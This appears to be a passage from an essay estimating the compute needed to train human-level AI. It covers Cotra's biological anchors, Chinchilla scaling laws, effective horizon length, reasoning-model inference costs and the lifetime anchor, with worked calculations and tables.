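The figures for Hex apply to weak players. As the programs approached perfect play, training and search became less interchangeable, until only one combination of the two would work. The last row is the least certain. Villalobos and Atkinson reached it by extending a curve over twice the range of their data, and on an easier set of mathematics problems the benefit of extra attempts levelled off. The exchange in that row also requires a quick and reliable way to check answers, such as running a program against automatic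 tests, and most work has no such check.

As a rule of thumb, each method of trading training compute against running compute should reduce one by about a factor of 10 and increase the other by somewhat more than a factor of 10. Combining methods might extend the savings to a factor of 100 or 1,000, but not much more, because many of them exploit the same inefficiencies.

So systems can reach the same level of performance with different combinations of training compute and running compute. If one system could match a person at 10^15 FLOP/s, another with a tenth of the training compute might do so at 10^16 or 10^17 FLOP/s. Villalobos and Atkinson mention this possibility. Nobody has measured this tradeoff for systems that do everything a person does, so the numbers could be quite different for them.

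Economics might still let us estimate training compute from running compute, because a company will try to choose the cheapest combination of the two. Suppose it spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on serving users. If ten times as much training compute would cut running compute tenfold, the company could spend 10 on each and reduce its total from 101 to 20. Epoch AI concludes that developers should spend roughly similar amounts on the two. More generally, if multiplying training compute by 10^β lets a company divide running compute by 10^α, the cheapest plan puts a fraction α/(α + β) of all compute into training. The split would become very uneven only if α and β differed by a factor of ten or so, and their measured values are closer than that.

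Actual spending roughly fits. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models. This is only a loose test, because the research figure presumably includes many experiments as well as final training runs.

But the argument concerns the total compute used to serve all users, while the brain figure estimates the compute needed to run one copy. To calculate the total, you would have to know how much people will use the system. A model that uses the same compute per second justifies far more training if a billion people use it than if a thousand do.

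### What reasoning models have changed

Villalobos and Atkinson had too little data on chains of thought at the time to include them in their estimates. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to write long ones. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This adds to the training compute, and the longer chains of thought add to the running compute, so it isn't obvious which of the two is responsible for the models' improvement.

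In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model that he assumed it was built from. The reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher on a set of hard mathematics problems, but only 6 points higher when he compared the two at the same answer length. The other 28 points came from letting the reasoning model write up to 30 times as much. On two other tests, longer answers accounted for 63% and 92% of the gain. Training and length aren't really separate causes, though, because the earlier model hadn't learned to use such long answers productively.

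Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates how much more reinforcement learning compute is needed to match an increase in compute per answer. In OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1, using 100 times more compute per answer raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the second gain is about half as large, Ord estimates that it would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the effect of 100 times more compute per answer.

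Increasing reinforcement learning was still cheap at first, because it was a tiny part of the total training cost. If it adds 1% to the cost of the original training on text, using ten times as much adds only 10%. Once it costs as much as the original training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Ord thinks the leading companies were near that point in late 2025, so he expects most further gains from this method to come from longer answers, which someone has to pay for each time the model is used.

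In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepts that longer answers explain much of the progress but doubts that they will stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total price fell only by a factor of about 3 in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the price of a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

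This is a good reply on price, but it supports the idea that running cost and training cost can change separately. Some of the saving comes from cheaper chips, which reduce the dollars spent but not the FLOP used. Some comes from training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, which uses more compute in training so that the model needs less when it runs. The saving may also be smaller in practice than on benchmarks, since small imitative models tend to do best on benchmarks and to be less reliable elsewhere.

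Epoch AI also questions the factor of 10,000, and its case here is stronger. Ord took his slopes from a few points on one company's charts, and a better training method can change the slope. In another group's smaller experiments, one method of reinforcement learning improved more than twice as fast with added compute as another. Ord checked his estimate against later OpenAI models and it fit them fairly well, but those models also differ in ways outsiders can't see.

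More recent data covers models from many developers. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by estimated training compute and compared how many tokens the best ones in each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave in 2023. The difference in FLOP may be smaller than the difference in tokens, because a model with less training is often smaller and so uses less compute per token.

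How much training can be replaced by running a model for longer varies with the task. Ruiloba Portilla found that gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much from additional tokens as gpt-oss-20b did on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but that the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. He also found that scores levelled off beyond some length in every period he examined, although the useful length has generally grown. So running a weak model for longer can replace some training, but on current evidence it can't replace all of it.

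### What the running cost does constrain

The running cost determines roughly how much compute training takes per token, but not how many tokens to train on. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as running the model on it, because it requires a backward pass as well as a forward pass. A system that uses 10^15 FLOP/s at 10 tokens per second uses 10^14 FLOP per token, so training it on one token takes about 3 × 10^14 FLOP. Training it on a billion tokens would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as GPT-3's training. Training the same system on 10^15 tokens would take 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

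An estimate of the compute per training step based on the compute needed to run the model can also be too low. If the developer pruned the model, most of the training happened on a larger network that took more compute to run. In reinforcement learning, the model may generate 20,000 tokens before its answer is graded, so each result takes at least 20,000 runs of the network. Ord estimates that this kind of training yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as training on text.

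Because training takes so many steps, the hardware that trains a system can afterwards run many copies of it. If a company trains the trillion-parameter model on 2 × 10^13 tokens in 100 days, its computers must sustain about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. When training ends, the same computers could run about 700,000 copies at 10 tokens per second, if they run models as efficiently as they train them. Training on ten times the data in the same 100 days would take ten times the hardware, which could then run 7 million copies. So for a given running cost and training time, the more compute a system takes to train, the more copies its developer can run afterwards.

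Other estimates are similar in size. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each producing 10 words per second. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected "millions" of copies of a future model, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its computing power, assuming large efficiency improvements before then.

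According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, and each running instance needs a few dozen. The training chips could therefore run only about a thousand instances, but each instance can process many users' requests together, so they can do the work of many more copies. How many more depends heavily on memory. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises an October 2026 estimate, based on memory instead of FLOP/s, that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million leading models at once. The estimate covers the whole world's supply of new chips, not one company's training hardware.

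The ability to run many copies also gives developers a reason to spend more on training. If a company with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies and also train a model that does twice as much work per FLOP, its output quadruples. Epoch AI uses this to argue that the work done by AI could grow faster than the supply of chips, at least until more training stops making the models more efficient.

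Long reasoning reduces the number of jobs those copies can do at once. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier essay by Ord, points out that if a new model needs 100 times more compute per task, its developer can use it for only a hundredth as many tasks. In the example above, hardware that could run 700,000 copies would handle only about 7,000 jobs at the original pace.

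## From the brain's rate to model size to training data

To turn a running cost into a training cost, you need the number of training tokens. In the method to which Cotra gives most weight, that number comes from the size of the network. A brain estimate gives the model's running cost, the running cost gives its number of parameters, and a scaling law gives the amount of data needed to train that many parameters. (A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a network's performance to its size, its training data and its training compute.)

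Cotra's report has six "biological anchors", which are estimates of training compute that start from a biological quantity. Three of them, which she calls the neural network anchors, use this method. These three assume the same network and differ only in how long it must run to produce one useful training signal.

### Cotra's formula

Cotra starts from 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain. She divides this by the FLOP each parameter uses per subjective second to get the number of parameters. In typical networks, each parameter uses 1 to 100 FLOP per forward pass. At her 0.1 to 10 passes per subjective second, that comes to 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per subjective second, which gives the model between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters.

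Within that range she picks about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters. She leans towards the higher ratios because smaller networks need less data, so researchers would try to limit the number of parameters. A model using 2 FLOP per parameter per token, at 10 tokens per second, would have nearly the same number, 5 × 10^14.

Cotra notes that 3 × 10^14 is slightly less than the number of synapses in the brain. This agreement adds little support, because the brain estimate multiplies the number of synapses by some factor and she then divides by a factor of similar size, so the result was likely to be close to the number of synapses.

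Her formula for the total is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the model's running cost in FLOP per subjective second.
- H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model must run to produce one data point.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α are constants from a scaling law, and K × P^α is the number of data points.

Her worked example uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, so a network with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many data points. The formula has no separate factor for the backward pass, which triples the compute per step, but a factor of three is small compared with the other uncertainties.

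Cotra's example is a model that learns to play an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes 3 × 10^9 parameters, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one subjective hour, since people need hours of play to get good at a game. The formula gives about 6.5 × 10^10 data points and a total training compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. (Her printed calculation has 10^11 where the number of parameters should be, but only 3 × 10^9 gives her total.) That is about 70 times GPT-3's training compute, for a network with less than a fiftieth of GPT-3's parameters. Most of the difference comes from the long horizon. At 2020 prices the training would have cost about $200 million, and Cotra thought this could explain why nobody had trained such a model.

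For a transformative model, she considers every horizon from one subjective second to about 32 subjective years plausible. She divides this range into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale, one for each anchor.

| Anchor | Effective horizon length | Middle of the range | Cotra's median training FLOP | Formula with single values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 | 2 × 10^32 |
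| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 2 × 10^35 |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 | 2 × 10^38 |

The last column is calculated from single values, with F at 10^16, P at 3 × 10^14 and the constants from the video game example. It doesn't match Cotra's medians because she gave the inputs probability distributions, simulated the result many times and took the median. The constants may also be a poor guide at this scale, since they come from an example with a network 100,000 times smaller. They give 650 trillion data points, while a commenter on her later post *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* puts the report's median at 22 trillion. Accounts of the report also differ on the medians. Epoch AI's visual summary gives 10^32 for the short anchor and 10^37 for the long one.

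### Where the data exponent comes from

Cotra based her value of α largely on scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), a shorter calculation that draws heavily on Cotra's, explains how such a law leads to a data requirement. Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models and fitted a formula to their loss, a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are. With D for the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β for constants measured by experiment, the formula is:

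loss = [(A/P)^α + B/D]^β

The term with P shrinks as the network grows, and the term with D shrinks as the training data grow. Training compute is roughly proportional to P × D, so with a fixed budget a developer can only increase one by reducing the other. If the developer makes the network x times smaller and uses x times as much data, the size term grows by a factor of x^α and the data term shrinks by a factor of x. The loss is lowest at the point where a small change in x makes no difference. There, the data term equals α times the size term, so:

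D = (B/α) × (P/A)^α

This is Cotra's K × P^α, with the other constants gathered into K. Kaplan and colleagues' measurements give an α of about 0.74 for language models. As a check, *Fermi estimate of future training runs* calculates that a network with GPT-3's training budget should have had 127 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's actual 175 billion. This check is weak because OpenAI used these scaling laws to plan GPT-3.

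Two years later, DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reported a different exponent. The researchers trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that as training compute grows, parameters and data should increase in equal proportion, which makes α equal to 1. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with the same amount of compute as Gopher, which has 280 billion, but on four times as much data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests and needed only about a quarter as much compute to run. The commonly recommended 20 training tokens per parameter comes from this result.

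Cotra has accepted the change in the exponent from 0.8 to 1. Jacob Hilton, an AI researcher, calculated in a comment on nostalgebraist's post that this change multiplies her estimate of training compute by 10 if a transformative model is 100,000 times larger than current ones.

This result is odd, since Chinchilla helped developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, pointed out that they could now reach any given level of performance with less compute, which ought to bring advanced AI closer. nostalgebraist agreed, but replied that the same discovery makes Cotra's method forecast a later arrival. Her method fixes the number of parameters at what a model would have if running it took about as much computation as a brain does. If researchers find that a network of that size should be trained on more data, the estimate of its training compute goes up, but the method doesn't account for the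 network also performing better. To correct for this, a forecaster would have to assume a smaller network, and can't work out how much smaller from a brain estimate.

An exponent of 1 isn't certain either. *Now this is forecasting*, a post about one of Epoch AI's forecasting models, reports that Epoch AI tried to replicate the Chinchilla scaling law and found inconsistencies in the data DeepMind presented. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, calls Chinchilla the most careful measurement for language at scale and finds some theoretical support for an exponent of 1. But experiments on other kinds of task have given very different exponents, from roughly 0.3 to 1.6 according to one reader's summary of the chart. Some of these are probably wrong, since earlier measurements for language were wrong too. For a network with 3 × 10^14 parameters, changing α by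 0.1 with K fixed changes the number of data points by a factor of 28.

### Why the brain estimate counts twice

With α at 1, the whole calculation fits on one line. A dense model that uses F FLOP/s at r tokens per second has F/(2r) parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it needs 10F/r training tokens. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so:

training FLOP = 6 × F/(2r) × 10F/r = 30 × F²/r²

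At 10^15 FLOP/s and 10 tokens per second, the model has 5 × 10^13 parameters and needs 10^15 training tokens, 500 times as many as Meta used for Llama-2 7B. Training it would take 3 × 10^29 FLOP, about a million times GPT-3's training compute. These figures are calculated from rules of thumb and are not forecasts by Carlsmith or Cotra.

F appears twice because a network that takes more compute to run has more parameters. With more parameters, the network needs both more compute per training token and more tokens. A tenfold error in the brain estimate therefore becomes a hundredfold error in the training estimate.

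| Estimate of running cost | FLOP/s | Training tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end of the main range | 10^13 | 10^13 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Byrnes, upper bound | 10^14 | 10^14 | 3 × 10^27 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | 10^15 | 3 × 10^29 |
| Cotra, central estimate | 10^16 | 10^16 | 3 × 10^31 |
| Carlsmith, high end of the main range | 10^17 | 10^17 | 3 × 10^33 |

Carlsmith's range spans four orders of magnitude in running compute, and therefore eight in training compute when training compute is proportional to F². Cotra's formula sets α at 0.8, which makes training compute proportional to F^1.8 instead. She raised the brain's 10^15 to 10^16, which multiplies her training estimate by about 63.

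The total is also inversely proportional to the square of r. If human speed is 3 tokens per second instead of 10, training takes 11 times as much compute, or about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Because F is fixed, a model that processes fewer tokens per second uses more FLOP on each one, so it must be larger. Across Cotra's range of 0.1 to 10 passes per second, the total runs from 3 × 10^29 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Brain scans and synapse counts could not narrow this range, because r describes how an engineer divides a model's work into steps.

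Real models are a useful check on the formula. In terms of active parameters it becomes 120 × P², and the models already discussed give the following comparison:

| Model | Active parameters | Training FLOP by the formula | Reported or estimated training FLOP | Actual compared with formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^23 | 12 times less |
| Llama-2 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 5.9 × 10^21 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 14 times more |
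| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 3.6 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 350 times more |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 5.1 billion | 3.1 × 10^21 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 1,600 times more |

The Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter gives the best dense model for a training budget, ignoring the cost of running the model afterwards. It was not meant to predict how developers would train their models, and their practice has since moved further from it. OpenAI trained GPT-3, before Chinchilla, on fewer than 2 tokens per parameter, and later developers have gone far beyond 20 to save on running costs. If a human-equivalent system departed from the rule as far as gpt-oss-120b does, its estimated training compute would rise from 3 × 10^29 FLOP to about 5 × 10^32. Nobody knows whether a developer would or could train a network of 50 trillion active parameters that way.

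### Which parameters to count

The gpt-oss models depart so far from the formula partly because they are mixtures of experts. In a dense network, the parameter count P determines both the compute per token and the amount of training data. A sparse network has two parameter counts, active and total. The active count determines the compute per token, but it isn't clear whether the data requirement depends on the active count, the total or something in between.

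gpt-oss-120b has 23 times as many total parameters as active ones. A sparse system with the same ratio, running at 10^15 FLOP/s and 10 tokens per second, would still have 5 × 10^13 active parameters but about 1.2 × 10^15 in total. Training it would take 3 × 10^29 FLOP at 20 tokens per active parameter, or 7 × 10^30 FLOP at 20 tokens per total parameter.

Cotra knew about this possibility in 2020 and mentions GShard, an early mixture-of-experts model from Google. She also points out that a program can do a lot of computing with very few parameters. Deep Blue had a modest number of adjustable values for judging positions and used most of its FLOP to search through moves. Her ratio of FLOP to parameters describes the networks people were building when she wrote. If a human-equivalent system had a different design, you couldn't work out its number of parameters from the FLOP needed to run it.

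### Whether the network has to be that large

The method also assumes that a network needs about as much computing to run as a brain to match one. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* treats this as an upper bound. It assumes that one forward pass uses as much computing as the brain does in a second. At 10 FLOP per parameter, Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP then gives 10^12 to 10^16 parameters. It also assumes, conservatively, that a brain performs each one-second task as well as a network of that size could after unlimited training on that task alone. A network with a normal amount of training must be about twice as large to do equally well.

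Most tasks probably use a small part of the brain, so a much smaller network should be enough for them. The genome also holds far too little information for evolution to have tuned every synapse separately. But evolution had a long time to improve the brain, and there was strong selection pressure to keep it small because extra neurons use energy. An artificial network might therefore have to be larger.

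*Fermi estimate of future training runs* finds that matching the brain in this way would take between 10^12 and 10^26 data points. That range covers fourteen orders of magnitude, compared with four for the network's size. The extra ten come mostly from uncertainty about the scaling law's constants for tasks other than predicting text.

A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives a further reason to expect a smaller network. An animal can grow a bigger brain more easily than it can double its training data, which would require living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast. The human brain may therefore be much larger than a designer with plentiful data would make it. Developers can get much more data than one person encounters in a lifetime, so a network far smaller than a brain might match a person's abilities.

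Another commenter replies that a larger network learns more from each new example. A small network with a huge amount of training might match a person's skills but still learn new ones much more slowly. He thinks learning speed is most of what we mean by intelligence, and he notes that people outperform language models on many tasks after seeing the equivalent of only a few billion tokens. The argument for a smaller network looks sound if the system only has to do existing jobs, but size may matter much more if it has to learn a new field as fast as a person. A scaling law fitted to text prediction doesn't measure that ability.

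### Effective horizon length

The largest uncertainty in Cotra's formula is H. She defines it as the average amount of data, measured in subjective seconds, that a model must process before you can tell with a given level of confidence whether a small change to it has made it better or worse. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes the definition in full. A model predicting text gets a signal after every token, but one learning to run a company might have to wait months to find out whether a decision was good, and luck would also have affected the outcome.

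The 30 × F²/r² formula leaves H out because it counts every token as a data point. If each data point took a subjective year instead, at 10 tokens per second, the 3 × 10^29 FLOP would become 10^38.

Cotra considers such long horizons mainly because current training methods learn slowly. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of play to master the video game StarCraft, while professional players train for a few years. GPT-3 read the equivalent of about 3,000 years of text and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job. She argues that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Researchers probably couldn't write a learning method that good by hand, so training would have to find one, a process called meta-learning. Evolution selected people's ability to learn over generations that lasted months or years, and judging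 which of two models learns better might take a similar amount of subjective time.

She also gives several reasons why the horizon could be much shorter. People can reward a step that they expect to help later, as parents do with homework. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into long ones. It may also need only a few long examples if most of what it has to learn is the same in short and long tasks. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes at least twenty. It beat human players mainly through better short-term tactics.

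When training mixes short and long data points, H is their average length, and a tiny share of long ones can account for most of it. Cotra gives an example with ten horizon lengths, each ten times the last, from one second to 10^9 seconds. A fraction q of the data has the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the rest has the next shortest, and so on. With q at 0.2, the average is 4.4 subjective years, and with q at 0.8, it's 15 subjective minutes. Even in the 15-minute case, more than half of the average comes from the longest data points, which are about one in two million of the total.

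*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* examines the formula's assumption that training compute rises in proportion to horizon length, H. Results from reinforcement learning partly support it. When many actions lead to one outcome, it is hard to tell which of them helped, so the signal gets noisier as the task gets longer and the model needs proportionally more attempts. But developers rarely train a model on a long task from scratch. They first train it on something easier or more plentiful, or give it gradually harder versions of the task. If most of the learning happens on short tasks, using the final task's length as H makes the formula's estimate far too high.

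Language models are the clearest example. Suppose a developer trains a model on 2 × 10^13 tokens of text and then has it attempt 10^8 problems at 20,000 tokens each. The problems add 2 × 10^12 tokens, a tenth as many as the text, and the average data point is still only 1.1 tokens long. In Cotra's terms this is short-horizon training, even though each attempt takes more than half an hour of subjective time. The balance changes if developers keep increasing reinforcement learning, which uses compute inefficiently. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* says it is between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less efficient than training on text. He gives no source, but Ord's estimate of at least 10,000 times falls in that range.

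H is difficult to measure directly, but *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* describes two ways to do it. Researchers can fit a scaling law for the task, which takes many expensive experiments that even OpenAI has made mistakes with. Or they can reason about how quickly the task gives feedback, which probably produces an overestimate. Someone learning to run a company, for example, gets most of their feedback from conversations and small decisions rather than from how the company turns out years later. Nobody knows how to break a long task into its short parts and weigh them. The author tentatively concludes that the formula can't be used to make reliable quantitative predictions, and leans towards the shorter horizons because developers have often found ways to turn long problems into short ones.

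Effective horizon length describes a training problem and is measured in the model's subjective time. It is easy to confuse with the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which describes a trained model's performance. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) warns that this is not how long an AI system can work on its own, because the system usually finishes such tasks much faster than a person.

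The difference matters for judging Cotra's anchors. In January 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Using that estimate as H in the formula would be a mistake. AI Futures Project guesses that about 90% of current training is next-token prediction, with most of the rest on short coding problems and essays. If that is roughly right, models have learned to do tasks that take people hours from data points that are mostly much shorter.

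That is good evidence against using a task's length as its effective horizon. It is weaker evidence against Cotra's long-horizon anchor, because that anchor concerns a system that can master a new field over months as efficiently as a person, and METR's tasks are much shorter.

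## A human lifetime counted as the training run

People also get their abilities by learning, and for them we know roughly how long it takes. Multiplying the brain's FLOP/s by that length of time gives a total in FLOP, with no need to assume a number of parameters, a number of tokens or a horizon length. Cotra calls the result the lifetime anchor. The argument has four premises:

1. A computer running at about 10^15 FLOP/s can do what a brain does.
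2. A person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to get from birth to peak productivity.
3. The brain's learning over those years is the counterpart of a training run.
4. Engineers can build systems that learn about as efficiently as people do.

Multiplying 10^15 by 10^9 then gives 10^24 FLOP as the compute needed to train a system that performs as well as an adult.

The lifetime total of about 10^24 FLOP is small. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program from 2019, took about 10^23 FLOP and cost roughly $1 million to train, so many companies could have afforded a run ten times as large. With the same brain estimate, the formula based on 20 tokens per parameter gives 3 × 10^29 FLOP, or 300,000 times the lifetime total.

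The length of the learning period has little effect on the total. Stopping the count at age 18 gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and Cotra notes that starting it at conception would make no real difference. The estimate of the brain's FLOP/s matters more, since the main range of 10^13 to 10^17 gives lifetime totals from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. But the total is proportional to this rate, so a tenfold error in the rate causes only a tenfold error in the total, compared with a hundredfold error when a scaling law is used.

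### Whether the brain estimate includes learning

Multiplying the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s by 32 years gives training compute only if that rate includes the operations that adjust synapses. Suppose a company runs a finished language model at the same rate for 32 years. The total is again 10^24 FLOP, but running the model doesn't change its parameters. The model can use information in the text it is currently processing, but none of that information carries over to the next conversation. A brain adjusts its synapses while it works, so the same 32 years leave it with new abilities.

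Carlsmith's estimate of the FLOP/s needed for everything a brain can do includes learning, because he counts learning a new task as one of those things. During learning, synapses get stronger or weaker, some for less than a second and others for years. Neurons also change how readily they fire, and the brain grows new connections and loses old ones.

The growth and loss of connections probably add very little. Carlsmith cites Zuo and colleagues (2005), who found that adult mice lost and formed 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, over two weeks. At that pace, a human brain with 10^14 synapses would replace about 3 million of them a second, while its synapses receive at least 10^13 signals a second. Even if each replacement took a million FLOP to model, the total would be 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, well under 1% of the brain estimate. A child's brain rewires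 faster than an adult's, but it would have to do so hundreds of times faster to change the result.

Changes in the strength of existing synapses are much more frequent, and the compute they require depends on how the brain learns, which nobody knows. Carlsmith therefore compares several models. In the simplest, a synapse gets stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the two neurons it joins, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Experts he consulted said that gradient descent, the method engineers use to train artificial networks, would take roughly twice the compute of a network that didn't learn. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token implies that it takes three times as much. A more elaborate model by Benna and Fusi gives each synapse several interacting variables, so that new memories don't erase old ones. It might multiply the compute by anything from 2 to 30.

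He also notes that ordinary signalling uses more than half of the energy in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which loosely suggests that learning doesn't take more computation than signalling does. He settles on 1 to 100 FLOP for learning each time a signal arrives at a synapse, the same range he allows for the signal itself.

This estimate could be far too low. If a model of learning had to update every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a signal arrived, each FLOP per update would add 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. The lifetime total would then be at least 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. Carlsmith considers this possible but doesn't think our ignorance of how brains learn is a reason to expect it. Byrnes's upper bound of 10^14 FLOP/s gives a lower lifetime total of 10^23 FLOP, but it allows only 1 FLOP per signal for everything, including learning, while Carlsmith allows at least 1 FLOP per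 signal for learning alone.

### Why Cotra raised the estimate to 10^27

Cotra doubts that a human lifetime is the right anchor, but she works out what using it would imply. She had assumed that an artificial system needs ten times as much compute as a brain to run. She thinks the factor for training should be larger, for four reasons.

Artificial networks already need far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3 trained on about 100 human lifetimes of experience, OpenAI's Dota 2 program on 200 and AlphaStar on 10,000. She expected that more capable systems would probably not need much less data.

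If the amount of data a network needs grows in proportion to its size, a network that takes ten times as much compute to run takes about a hundred times as much to train, because it processes about ten times as many examples and uses about ten times as much compute on each.

Cotra also likens the brain's FLOP/s to the energy a manufactured object uses while it operates, and the FLOP of a whole lifetime to the energy needed to make the object. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her, had briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. He found that the human versions tend to take 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. If training resembles manufacturing, engineers should fall further short of nature in the compute needed for training than in the compute needed for running.

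Finally, babies may be born with expectations about faces, solid objects or the structure of language that make learning faster. Engineers might be able to build the same expectations into a network, but they would need extra compute either to find out how or to train the network without them.

The arguments about experience and about parameters overlap, since both depend on networks needing more data. The comparison with manufacturing is the weakest of the four. It rests on a short survey of physical devices, and a second copy of a device costs about as much to make as the first, while copying a trained network is almost free.

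Cotra chose a factor of 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily", which moves the median to 10^27 FLOP. Her distribution around that median has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a long tail towards higher values. In effect, she gave a 50% chance that, if the lifetime anchor is right, 1,000 lifetimes of brain computation would be enough to train a transformative model with 2020 methods.

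### Why she raised it again to 10^28

Even after this change, the anchor implied a good chance that companies could already afford to train a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion. Cotra thought that if this were true, some company would have trained one, or would at least have been making a great deal of money from less capable models. The value AI added to the economy would also have had to jump from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hundreds of trillions, with few steps in between.

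She therefore ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run. She left the probabilities above 10^27 alone and discounted those in between, with smaller discounts closer to 10^27. This removed about 30% of the anchor's probability and moved the median of what remained to 10^28. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% in her final mixture of anchors.

The argument from company behaviour was reasonable in 2020 but indirect. No company had yet tried a training run of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, so the absence of a transformative model showed only that people with money to spend didn't expect such a run to succeed, or hadn't thought of it, not that it would fail. AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP all went into learning one video game, so it is poor evidence of what the same compute could do with better training material.

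### How much of the gap is data

The lifetime total of 10^24 FLOP and the scaling-law total of 3 × 10^29 start from the same rate of 10^15 FLOP/s. To see why they differ, we can write the training cost of a network in terms of experience:

training FLOP ≈ 3 × running FLOP/s × seconds of experience

The factor of 3 covers the backward pass. The scaling law implies 10^15 tokens, which at 10 tokens per second is 10^14 seconds of experience, or 100,000 lifetimes. The lifetime anchor uses only one lifetime, and it omits the factor of 3 because the brain estimate already includes learning. The gap therefore consists of a factor of 100,000 from data and a factor of 3 from the backward pass.

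The same formula explains why training GPT-3 took only 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the lifetime total, even though it used 100 lifetimes' worth of text. Running GPT-3 at human reading speed, about 3 tokens per second, takes roughly 10^12 FLOP/s. That is a thousandth of the brain estimate, which more than offsets the extra text.

With exactly 10^24 FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, a developer would train a network of about 90 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens of text. That is nothing like a brain, which has at least 10^14 synapses and learns from one lifetime of experience. In 2023, Meta used 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train a similar model, the largest Llama-2, which has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 2 trillion tokens. It could write fluent text and answer many questions, but it fell far short of doing everything an adult can do.

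William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that if brains followed the same scaling law as artificial networks, a brain would make the best use of its computation by learning from about 10,000 times as much data as a person gets. So either people have many more synapses than they can use well, or brains learn in a way that the scaling law doesn't describe.

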